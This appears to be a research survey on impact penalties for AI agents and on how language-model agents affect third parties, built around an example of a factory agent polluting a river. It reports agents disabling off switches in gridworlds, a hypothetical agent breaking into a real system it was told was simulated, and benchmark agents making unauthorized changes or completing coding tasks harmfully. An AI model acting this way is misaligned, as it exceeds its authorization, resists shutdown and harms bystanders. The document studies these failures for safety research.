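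## Measuring side effects with a coarse model

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested for an incomplete reward was to stop the agent from changing things the reward omits. Researchers call such changes side effects and usually discourage them with an impact penalty, which subtracts from the agent's reward in proportion to the side effects its model predicts.

In principle, this could protect the residents downstream of the factory without anyone having to list them. The agent would incur a penalty for a large change to the river, whoever drank from it. But the agent calculates the penalty with its own world model, so if the model leaves out the river, the penalty won't include changes to it.

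### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally, the agent walks around a vase in its path instead of breaking it, but still breaks eggs if its task is to make an omelette.

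The designer has to choose the baseline, and there are three main options.

- Starting state: the world as it was when the agent began. This gives the agent a reason to prevent all change, including change that other people want.
- Inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. This can lead the agent to undo its own work. If it earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, it may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it.
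- Stepwise inaction: the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent pays for each action once, so it has no reason to undo anything.

The third option requires simulating the future. Just after the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, so comparing the present states would miss the harm. The model therefore runs two simulations, one with the latest action and one without it. In both, the agent does nothing afterwards.

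To measure deviation, Krakovna and colleagues use $R(x;y)$, which is how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. In the simplest version, it is the probability that the agent can get there at all. Relative reachability is then

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right),$$

the average loss of reachability over all states. A cruder measure, which only considers whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

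Suppose the factory's model has two yes-or-no variables, clean tanks and a clean river, which makes four states. A fast cycle leaves solvent in the riverbed permanently. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four states. After a fast cycle, it can no longer reach the two with a clean river, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. With $\beta = 20$, this subtracts 10 from the fast cycle's score. The fast cycle scored 6 when the reward ignored the residents, so it now scores −4, and the agent chooses the slow cycle, which scores 0.

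If the model merges states that differ only in the residents' water, as value-equivalent models may, it has two states left, and the agent can reach both after either cycle. The penalty is then zero, so the fast cycle still scores 6 however large the penalty's weight $\beta$ is.

Even with a complete model, relative reachability measures lost possibilities, not lost welfare. If the model had a variable for the colour of a tank, permanently painting the tank would also put half the states out of reach, so it would incur the same penalty as permanently polluting the river. The penalty also shrinks with each additional group harmed. If three villages drew water from three separate streams, polluting the first would add a penalty of 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, because each halves the number of states that remain reachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more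 weight, perhaps using human feedback, which could correct the first problem for people the raters know about.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could earn from $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then did its best by that standard. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

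$$R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The argument for using random goals is that different goals often depend on the same things. For example, paint on the factory floor interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue many random goals will therefore probably also stay able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it, and they can correct the reward later.

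The absolute value means that the agent is penalized for gaining abilities as well as losing them. Turner and colleagues chose this to deter the agent from disabling its off switch. Disabling the switch leaves the agent better able to pursue almost any goal than it would be if someone switched it off, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. The disadvantage is that the agent is also penalized for improvements. Removing old solvent from the riverbed could be penalized as much as putting it there.

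### Coarse descriptions of the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose a penalty for much more powerful systems. The designers choose millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ is the list of their values in world $w$, and $X$ is the event that the AI is switched on, the penalty is

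$$\max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

This model is coarse on purpose. Switching on an AI always moves some particles, so an exact comparison would penalise everything it did. The designers hope that no AI could take over the world without changing some of the listed facts. But an AI could poison one town without changing any of them, unless the list included something like the town's hospital admissions.

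Armstrong and Levinstein point out in a footnote that when an AI predicts an outcome poorly, its probabilities for that outcome with the AI on and off tend to be closer together. They consider this helpful because it keeps chaotic accidents from counting as high impact, as when an AI makes a voter's breakfast and happens to swing a close election. But it also shrinks the penalty for harming the residents. Suppose illness in the town is the only fact on the list, and its probability is 90% with the AI on and 10% with it off. An accurate model gives a penalty of 0.8. A vague model that puts the probabilities at 58% and 42% gives 0.16.

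They also consider defining low impact as being undetectable later. They call a person who lived in 19th-century London and left no surviving record "a definitional example of low impact". This may fairly describe the person's effect on later history. But an injury to that person would probably have left no record either, so an AI that caused it would also count as low impact. The same would apply if residents fell ill and nobody recorded the cause.

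### Harms that arrive late

Discounting also shrinks the penalty for a harm that arrives late. Suppose one auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step on which the town's water is clean, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. If the agent does nothing, this reward is worth $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. Solvent that arrived immediately and stayed would remove all 20. Solvent that arrives after 60 steps removes

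$$20 \times 0.95^{60} \approx 0.92,$$

or about 4.6% as much. With a discount factor of 0.996, which Turner and colleagues used in their experiments, the figure would be 79%.

Limited training can favor a low discount factor. In one test, Turner and colleagues found that the agent performed best with a factor of about 0.996 and worse closer to 1, because it needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) used 0.97, partly because higher factors made it hard for its agents to explore. At 0.97, a harm 60 steps away would count 16% as much as an immediate one.

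The length of the simulation also matters. The version of Turner and colleagues' penalty that needs the least computation compares an action with doing nothing for one step. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately seems to change very little. With a discount factor of 0.996 and an auxiliary reward of 1 per step for staying on, the penalty before scaling is 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250. Longer simulations correct this but take more computation. Turner and colleagues' longer version compares the two futures at one later time, and Krakovna and colleagues object that this misses effects after that time. They instead compare the futures at every step, giving later steps less weight.

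### Noise that looks like harm

Noise in the simulations causes the opposite error. Suppose the agent simulates the residents' welfare with and without an action, and pays a penalty equal to the absolute difference. The estimated difference has random noise with a standard deviation of $s$. If the true effect is zero, the noise is positive half the time and negative half the time, but the absolute value makes it positive every time, so it never cancels. The average penalty is

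$$s\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,s.$$

Take $s = 4$. The fast cycle harms the residents by 8 and the slow cycle doesn't affect them. If the agent does nothing, the tanks stay dirty and the factory loses 5.

| Option | Score before penalty | Exact penalty | Score | Average noisy penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast cycle | 6 | 8 | −2 | 8.1 | −2.1 |
| Slow cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | −3.2 |
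| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The agent runs the slow cycle under the exact penalty, but under the noisy one it does best on average by running the fast cycle. The noise adds 3.2 to the penalty for the harmless slow cycle and only 0.1 to the penalty for the harmful fast one, so the gap between them shrinks from 8 to 4.9. If leaving the tanks dirty lowered the agent's score by only 1, the agent would stop cleaning them, because doing nothing is the only option the noise doesn't affect.

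The measure therefore misses real effects that the model omits. It also registers false effects because of noise, but these don't necessarily make the agent more careful about the residents.

With more computation, the agent could average four independent pairs of simulations. This would halve $s$, enough to make the slow cycle the better option again. Using the same random draws in both simulations can also cancel much of the noise. Penalising only losses would cut the average penalty for the slow cycle to 1.6, but it would also remove the protection against disabling the off switch. An agent could instead correct for the noise by pulling its estimates towards zero, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model, but with their $D$ at 0.2, the residents' loss of 8 would be estimated at 1.6 on average.

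### Tests in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and deviation measure in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. They scaled performance so that the unwanted behaviour scored 0 and the best possible behaviour scored 1.

In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly with or without disturbing the dish. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with relative reachability and the starting-state baseline scored 0 because they took the sushi off the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the penalty gave them a reason to stop the person from eating. Both inaction baselines avoided this interference. In another world, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good. Agents without a penalty scored 0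 there, while agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds and 30 random auxiliary rewards.

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person who is pacing | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
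| Saving a vase and then letting it break | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Relative reachability used the inaction baseline in this comparison and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and absolute differences, as their own method does. They also found that as few as five random rewards were enough in the crate world, which supports their argument that different goals depend on the same things.

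The agent avoids bumping into the person because a collision removes them from the grid, which changes the states the agent can reach. The penalty protects the person in the same way it protects the crate. If the agent injured someone without changing the grid, the penalty would be zero.

None of these experiments tested a coarse model. The agents could see the whole grid, and both groups of researchers supplied a perfect model for their main simulations of inaction. The results are therefore good evidence about the incentives each formula creates when predictions are accurate, but not about how much harm a poor model would fail to predict.

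### What the SafeLife agents could see

SafeLife is a harder test. Wainwright and Eckersley based it on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain patterns. The board also contains fragile green patterns that don't affect the reward, and a small disturbance can spread far through them.

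Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing the board the agent leaves behind with the board as it would have been without the agent. They average each version over 1,000 further steps, then calculate how far the living cells would have to move to turn one average into the other.

This score is noisy because some boards contain sources that create yellow cells at random. Even without any interference, two runs differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells. Halving this error would take 4,000 steps instead of 1,000.

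*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks, using only one auxiliary reward. A neural network learned to compress a blurred image of the screen into a single number, which served as that reward.

| Task | Side effects compared with an ordinary agent | Task reward compared with an ordinary agent |
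|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Create patterns, with random sources | 39% | 111% |

A simpler penalty on any change from the starting board reduced side effects more on the second and third tasks. Agents trained with it usually earned no reward on the fourth task, because the board kept changing by itself.

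A single number worked, even though it describes the board extremely coarsely. In a separate test with more numbers, up to 64, side effects mostly increased, apparently because the agent found the richer auxiliary rewards harder to learn. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many goals harder at once, so the damage will affect almost any goal. A coarse penalty can therefore protect things it doesn't describe, if damaging them also affects something it does describe. It might protect the operators, since an accident that injures them would probably damage equipment too. It probably wouldn't protect the residents, because the solvent can make them ill without changing anything at the factory.

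The experiments provide little evidence about damage out of view. The agent saw a window of 25 by 25 cells centred on itself. SafeLife's benchmark boards are 26 by 26 and wrap around at the edges, so on a board of that size the agent would see 625 of the 676 cells, or 92%. The side-effect score covered the whole board, but the published results separate damage by cell colour, not by whether the agent could see the cells. Turner and colleagues note that they had not tested the method under partial observability, and that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect. A more informative experiment would shrink the window to, say, 9 by 9 and score the damage inside and outside it separately.

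This gap is common. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, compared ten methods and classified five, including relative reachability, as assuming the agent can observe its side effects. They list partial observability as an open problem and add that such penalties rely on the agent's description of the world being good enough to calculate the deviation. As an alternative, they discuss having a person change the surroundings so that the agent does less damage. A filter on the factory's drain would protect the residents even if the agent's model never included them.

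### Counting other people's futures

The penalties so far depend on what the agent itself can do or predict about the world in general. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead reward the agent for leaving the world in a good state for others. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, its final reward is

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s').$$

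Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward at that step. Each value function $V$ describes how well someone else could do starting from $s'$. The agent may not know who will come next or what they will want, so $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is the right description. The caring coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own reward and other people's futures, respectively. Another version gives each person their own coefficient, which acts as a moral weight.

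Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also propose two versions that are more cautious. The worst-case version replaces the average with the lowest value among the functions with nonzero probability. The worst-off version calculates each person's expected value and uses the lowest.

The worst-case version could help people whose existence is uncertain. Suppose the factory agent assigns a 10% chance to people drinking from the river, and predicts that they would lose 8 from a fast cycle if they do. Ignoring the discount factor, the average version subtracts 0.8, so the fast cycle scores 5.2. The worst-case version subtracts 8, so the fast cycle scores −2 and the agent runs the slow cycle.

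However, both cautious versions depend on people's level of welfare rather than on how much the agent's choice changes it. Suppose the model also includes a patient in another city whose welfare is −20 whatever the factory does. The lowest welfare is then −20 under both cycles, even if the fast cycle lowers the residents' welfare from 0 to −8, so the agent would run the fast cycle after all.

In the main experiments, two agents have to make boxes in a small workshop with only one key. The table gives the results when both work at the same time and $\alpha_1$ is 1.

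| Weight on the second agent ($\alpha_2$) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so it will return the key if it gives the second agent's loss any weight above 1/90. This suggests that a coarse estimate may do little harm when protecting someone takes only a small sacrifice. An agent that estimated the benefit at a fifth of its true size would still return the key, but an agent whose model omitted the second agent would not. The factory's choice requires a more accurate estimate. The fast cycle earns 6 more than the slow one but leaves the residents 8 worse off, so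 the agent protects them only if it counts at least three quarters of their loss.

In another example, an agent chooses where to leave a doll for other agents to play with. It leaves the doll close to most of them under the average version, and where it suits the farthest agent under the worst-case version. Under a third version, which counts losses but not gains, it doesn't move the doll because doing so would make one agent worse off.

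These experiments give the agent suitable value functions, so they test how it uses knowledge about others, not how it gets that knowledge. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they have not addressed how to obtain a realistic distribution. They also mention the problem of comparing different people's gains and losses on a single scale.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) avoids some of this difficulty by having the agent imagine itself in another's place. In the first experiment, a robot shares a room with a cat, and each can hurt the other in a collision. The robot values the cat's situation by imagining their positions swapped and estimating how well it would do in the cat's place. Robots that gave more weight to the cat's situation hurt the cat less often but took longer to learn to survive.

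The robot could see only a square of 5 by 5 cells, so the cat was often unobserved. But the program gave the robot the cat's position even when the cat was out of view, which Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge "requires omniscience". Their algorithm also considers only the closest other agent, so it would ignore any cats farther away, much as LiveWorld drops the monitor farthest from the camera.

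### With and without a model of people

Penalties on the agent's own abilities don't require a model of people, which can be an advantage. The two approaches protect the residents in different circumstances.

| What the model includes | Penalty on the agent's own abilities | Reward for other people's futures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the river nor the residents | No protection | No protection |
| The river, but nobody who uses it | Discourages pollution | No protection |
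| The river and the residents | Discourages pollution, but may treat it like a repainted tank | Discourages pollution according to the estimated harm |

The second row is probably the strongest argument for the older penalties, because a developer is more likely to include a river in a model than to find out who lives along it. In the third row, rewarding other people's futures works better, because it can distinguish serious harms from trivial ones and doesn't penalise the agent for cleaning up the riverbed. A designer could combine the two methods, using the older penalties for people nobody has identified and rewarding the futures of everyone else.

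### Recent successors

Most of these results date from 2017 to 2021 and come from small simulated tasks. Progress on the basic theory has been slow. *Low impact agency*, a 2023 review, still reports problems with defining low impact and with building systems that have it.

More recent work studies side effects in language-model agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) and *HarvestBench* (2026) measure them, and *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) also tests a penalty. In that study, agents did favours for one team that could harm an absent team. Penalising the harm reduced the share of these risky favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also did fewer favours overall (70.5%, down from 77.5%).

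*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of attainable utility preservation but replaces the agent's value estimates with scores from separate overseers. An overseer whose model includes the river could therefore penalise a fast cycle even if the agent's model stopped at the drain.

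## How language models and agents treat third parties

Language-model agents already send emails, move meetings and edit files, and their mistakes can affect people who had no part in the request. Some benchmarks record these side effects, while other studies ask models whose interests they would put first. The agents in this research don't plan with a separate world model, so applying the results to the factory agent is an inference.

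### Unauthorized changes in office work

*Task Success Is Not Enough* introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the user has authorized. A program replays everything the agent did and flags any change that isn't on the list. Eleven models attempted every task. They made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of runs. In 7.6% of runs, someone outside the workspace could see the unauthorized change.

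If agents mainly neglected outsiders, they should make unauthorized changes most often on tasks where their actions can affect outsiders. The table shows how often they made such changes in four situations. The last column is calculated from the published rates and the number of tasks of each kind.

| Situation | All requests | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated record | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
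| Outsiders within reach | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Linked records | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Related records in several tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |

The rate changed little when outsiders were within reach, but roughly doubled when records were linked, as in email threads or recurring meetings. An agent that cancels a whole series of meetings when the user asked it to cancel one has probably lost track of how the records are connected, regardless of who attends.

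The last two columns show that almost all of the extra errors came from ambiguous requests. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but the thread contains two emails with that subject. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases, but with linked records they usually picked one without asking. When the request was clear, they handled linked records as well as isolated ones. They seem to fail mainly because they don't notice when linked records give a request two possible meanings, or notice and guess anyway.

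This is only an association, because the tasks in the four situations also differ in other ways. The two highest rates come from only 8 and 13 tasks. Overall, the rate was 11.4 percentage points higher with linked or cross-tool records than in the other two situations (95% interval 2.0 to 20.8).

SABench also measures authorization, which is different from harm. In one task, a client complains by email about a software fault, and the user asks the agent to reply. Four of the eleven models also added a comment to the internal ticket about the same fault. SABench counts the comment as a violation, though a manager might welcome it. Conversely, an authorized action can hurt someone and still get a perfect score. The factory agent has permission to run a fast cycle, so a benchmark like this would record no violation when the solvent reached the river.

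The tasks most like the factory case are those in which a permitted change could have side effects on other people. An agent might move a meeting, as asked, and then send outside partners new invitations that nobody requested. Agents made unauthorized changes in 6.5% of these runs, the lowest rate among the benchmark's four kinds of trap.

### Smaller models and stricter instructions

SABench includes a larger and a smaller model from each of three companies, which allows a rough check on the effect of model size. If a tighter compute limit made agents neglect outsiders in particular, smaller models should make more mistakes, and a larger share of those mistakes should affect outsiders.

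| Larger / smaller model | Runs with an unauthorized change | Runs with one visible to outsiders | Outsiders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 7.5% / 17.4% | 4.0% / 6.0% | 53% / 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 5.5% / 12.4% | 2.5% / 6.5% | 45% / 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4% / 12.4% | 5.0% / 6.5% | 37% / 52% |

In all three pairs, the smaller model made more mistakes that outsiders could see. These made up a larger share of the smaller model's mistakes than of the larger model's in two pairs, but a much smaller share in the third, so there is no consistent sign that outsiders suffer most.

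The comparison is weak because some of these shares come from fewer than 20 runs and the models in each pair differ in more than size. Caution also explains part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's low rate. On 17.3% of the clear tasks, it asked an unnecessary question instead of acting, compared with 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Changing the instructions had a larger effect. On 115 tasks, most with ambiguous requests or linked records, the researchers told three models to stop and ask before contacting an outsider or changing anything the user hadn't named.

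| Model | Visible to outsiders: usual instructions | Visible to outsiders: told to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 14.8% | 1.7% |

The share of users' goals that the models achieved also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. But each network was the same size before and after, so it already had the capacity to recognize most of the outsiders it was about to contact. The usual instructions had done less to prompt it to check.

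A rule like this protects people the agent contacts directly. It wouldn't help the residents downstream of the factory, because the agent never writes to them and the user asked for its action.

### Harmful ways to finish a harmless task

Coding agents can also complete a task correctly but cause harm in the process. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents on 150 harmless programming tasks, each with two hidden tests, one for whether the agent completed the task and one for a specific kind of harm. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another without duplicating them if it runs twice. An agent prevented the duplication by emptying the first file, which the user hadn't asked it to change.

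On average, the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks. They did the harm while completing 58.2%, and completed only 37.0% safely.

These figures are weak evidence of how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers built the benchmark by having an AI reword ordinary tasks until an agent completed one harmfully, then kept the 150 best examples. The figures are better evidence that greater capability alone doesn't remove the problem, since every agent in the final test was stronger than the models used to build the benchmark and still completed tasks harmfully.

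In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), Jones, Zhang and colleagues had used a similar search on agents that operate a computer's desktop. In their main example, a user wants a new account with limited access, and the agent turns on password logins for the whole machine, which makes everyone else with an account on it easier to attack. Small, innocent changes of wording produced hundreds of harmful actions from leading agents.

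Jones and colleagues count only cases in which the agent's written reasoning shows that it chose the harmful step. They exclude slips such as clicking the wrong button, which more capable agents would probably stop making. They trace many of the counted cases to instructions that leave out a constraint or give the agent too much discretion. This is more like a reward that omits the residents than a model too small to include them.

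Instructions can also mislead an agent about who exists. Suppose developers test an agent's hacking skills and tell it that every system it can reach is simulated, but a configuration error has connected the agent to the internet. The agent sees signs that one of the systems is real, gives those signs little weight and breaks in.

The agent has reason to think that the owner of that system, a third party, doesn't exist. If it puts the chance that the system is real at 1%, it will apply an as-if discount, counting only 1% of the expected harm to the owner. The false instruction explains this discount at least as well as limited computation does, because an agent with unlimited computing power would also give some weight to what its developers had told it. Researchers could separate the two causes by running such a test in a sealed environment, with and without the instruction and with different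 amounts of reasoning.

### Asking models about relationships

Other researchers ask models what they would do or prefer. These questions mention everyone involved, so nobody is unobserved. In the formula used for the factory's score, the questions measure the weight $w_i$ that a model gives to a person's loss. They don't test whether the model would have estimated that loss, $\hat{h}_i$, if the question hadn't mentioned the person. A model could therefore treat everyone equally in a questionnaire and still plan a cleaning cycle without considering the river.

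*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime. The crime ranges from minor to critical, and the wrongdoer is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. Each scenario ends with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model would.

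The models predicted that people would report only about half of the crimes, and fewer when the wrongdoer was close to them. When asked what they would do themselves, the models chose to report more than 90% of the time, about as often as they said reporting was right. They could evidently predict people's partiality without adopting it, so partiality in training data doesn't have to carry over into a model's choices, at least when the question is this direct.

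However, the study varied how close the witness was to the wrongdoer but did not vary how close anyone was to the victim, so it offers little evidence on whether a distant victim counts for less. A better test of this would keep the wrongdoer the same and move the victim from next door to another continent, or from this year to fifty years from now.

### Trading lives between countries

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did compare people in different places. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in two countries, and used the choices to give each outcome a utility score. For each country $X$, they then fitted the curve

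$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

where $N$ is the number of lives. The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that has the same utility as a single life in the other. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, gives the full order from first to last: Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans. This is roughly the reverse of what we would expect if models discounted distant people who are rare in their training data, since English-language data almost certainly contain much more about Americans than about Nigerians.

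The size of the ratios is less certain than it looks, partly because of the logarithm. Suppose $a$ is the same for both countries. One Japanese life then equals $N$ American lives when

$$\ln N = \frac{b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}}}{a}.$$

A gap of 2.3 between the two countries gives an exchange rate of 10 if $a$ is 1, and 100 if $a$ is 0.5. A small $a$ means the model's answers depend little on how many people are saved, so an extreme exchange rate may come from insensitivity to numbers as much as from a strong preference for one nationality.

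Critics have also questioned the forced choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared two rating scales for the same countries. Scores were fairly uniform on a five-point scale, where the midpoint allowed a model to value the lives equally, but a hierarchy appeared on a four-point scale with no midpoint. A model that is nearly indifferent between countries may look strongly biased if it can't choose a tie.

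The question's wording is a further problem, because it asked which of two states of the world a model preferred without saying that the people in the other option would die. Hearing that someone in Norway has survived cholera is partly bad news, because it suggests that there is cholera in Norway. A model could therefore prefer one such report to another without valuing one person more than the other. When a critic repeated the test on GPT-4o and stated who would die, the rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7.

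In reply to such criticism, the paper's first author reported, without giving figures, that the exchange rates moved much closer to one when models reasoned before answering. This is the most direct evidence here that a reasoning budget affects how a model values people, and it suggests that some of the inequality comes from answering without reasoning first. But GPT-4o's answers without reasoning undervalued Americans, so this doesn't support a discount on distant people either.

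Models' choices also depend on the task that surrounds the question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, but for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Of the six categories they tested, the order was least stable, by one measure, for lives saved in different regions.

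Trhlik and colleagues let the models reason for up to 768 tokens before each choice, and found similar patterns when the models had to answer immediately. So letting a model reason this much doesn't make its values independent of context.

They also had the models compare 15 countries on qualities such as culture and "vibes". On the subjective qualities, the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models leaned towards countries in the Global South. All five models shifted further towards the Global South when writing a video script, and towards the Global North when they had no task. These results show no sign of a fixed bias against places far from a model's developers, though they measure opinions about countries rather than about anyone's welfare.

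Newer models may behave differently. Arctotherium ran a similar test on later models and found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that valued people roughly equally across race and sex. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but its questions are about which countries to trust and whose growing influence to welcome. It also switches off the models' extended reasoning. Running the original questions about lives with reasoning on and off would be a more useful test.

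### Delay and model size

Mazeika and colleagues also measured how models discount delayed money. They offered a choice between \$1,000 now and a larger or smaller sum up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbola, the curve that Gabaix and Laibson derived from noisy simulation.

Noise is still a doubtful explanation. The hyperbola fitted larger models better, even though larger models should simulate the future with less noise. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, and these may well have been the noisiest. A simpler explanation is that the models learned a human pattern from human text. The money was offered to the person choosing, so the results don't measure how much weight a model would give to someone else who lives later.

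*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) compares models of different sizes on general moral views, including impartial beneficence, the idea that people should help others equally regardless of their relationship to them. Most models strongly endorsed this idea. Small models endorsed it most strongly, while larger models' answers were closer to those of ordinary people. If limited capacity made models discount strangers, small models should have endorsed it less strongly than larger ones.

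Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, instead found that larger models' moral judgments generally differed more from those of ordinary people. Each model rated how wrong the behavior was in 116 short scenarios, and Kirgis compared the ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The larger and more capable models put less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care and fairness. Kirgis had suggested in advance that larger models might have a wider "moral circle", but the scenarios didn't vary how distant the victims were.

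The two studies addressed different questions, so they don't necessarily conflict. Neither shows that larger models would do more for the residents. Even a small model can answer that strangers matter equally, because it doesn't have to work out which strangers are downstream to do so.

### How a reasoning budget might divide

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, offer a theory of what a limited agent gives up when it does have to work this out. They describe everyone who might matter as a network, with a link wherever one person's condition directly affects another's. An agent can simplify the network by merging people into groups, but must then treat everyone in a group identically. The theory defines two quantities:

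- breadth: the number of groups plus the number of links between them
- depth: the number of steps ahead that the agent evaluates

With a fixed budget, an agent can increase one only by reducing the other.

Suppose the computation a forecast takes is its breadth multiplied by its depth, and the factory agent can use at most 20 units. If it models the operators, the night staff and the residents as three groups with two links, for a breadth of 3 + 2 = 5, it can look four steps ahead. That is just far enough to predict that the solvent will reach the town. If it instead divides the residents into people with wells, people with filtered taps and people who are already ill, it has five groups and four links. The breadth rises to 9, and the agent can look only two steps ahead. Its model of the residents is more detailed, but its forecast ends before the solvent reaches any of them.

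In this example, the agent can either represent the residents only as one average group or describe them well but never evaluate the harm. The operators are one step away, so the agent can always consider them. A larger budget of 36 would cover all five groups and all four steps.

Researchers could test this prediction on existing language models. They could describe the factory and its river, ask a model to choose a cleaning cycle without mentioning the residents, and repeat the request with several reasoning budgets. They would record which groups appear in the model's reasoning, how many steps it follows and which cycle it picks, then repeat the test with the residents named in the request. If small budgets removed the residents from the model's reasoning before the operators, and naming the residents made the model choose the slow cycle again, the compute limit would be the likely cause.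 If the model ignored the residents at every budget, its training or instructions would be the more likely cause.
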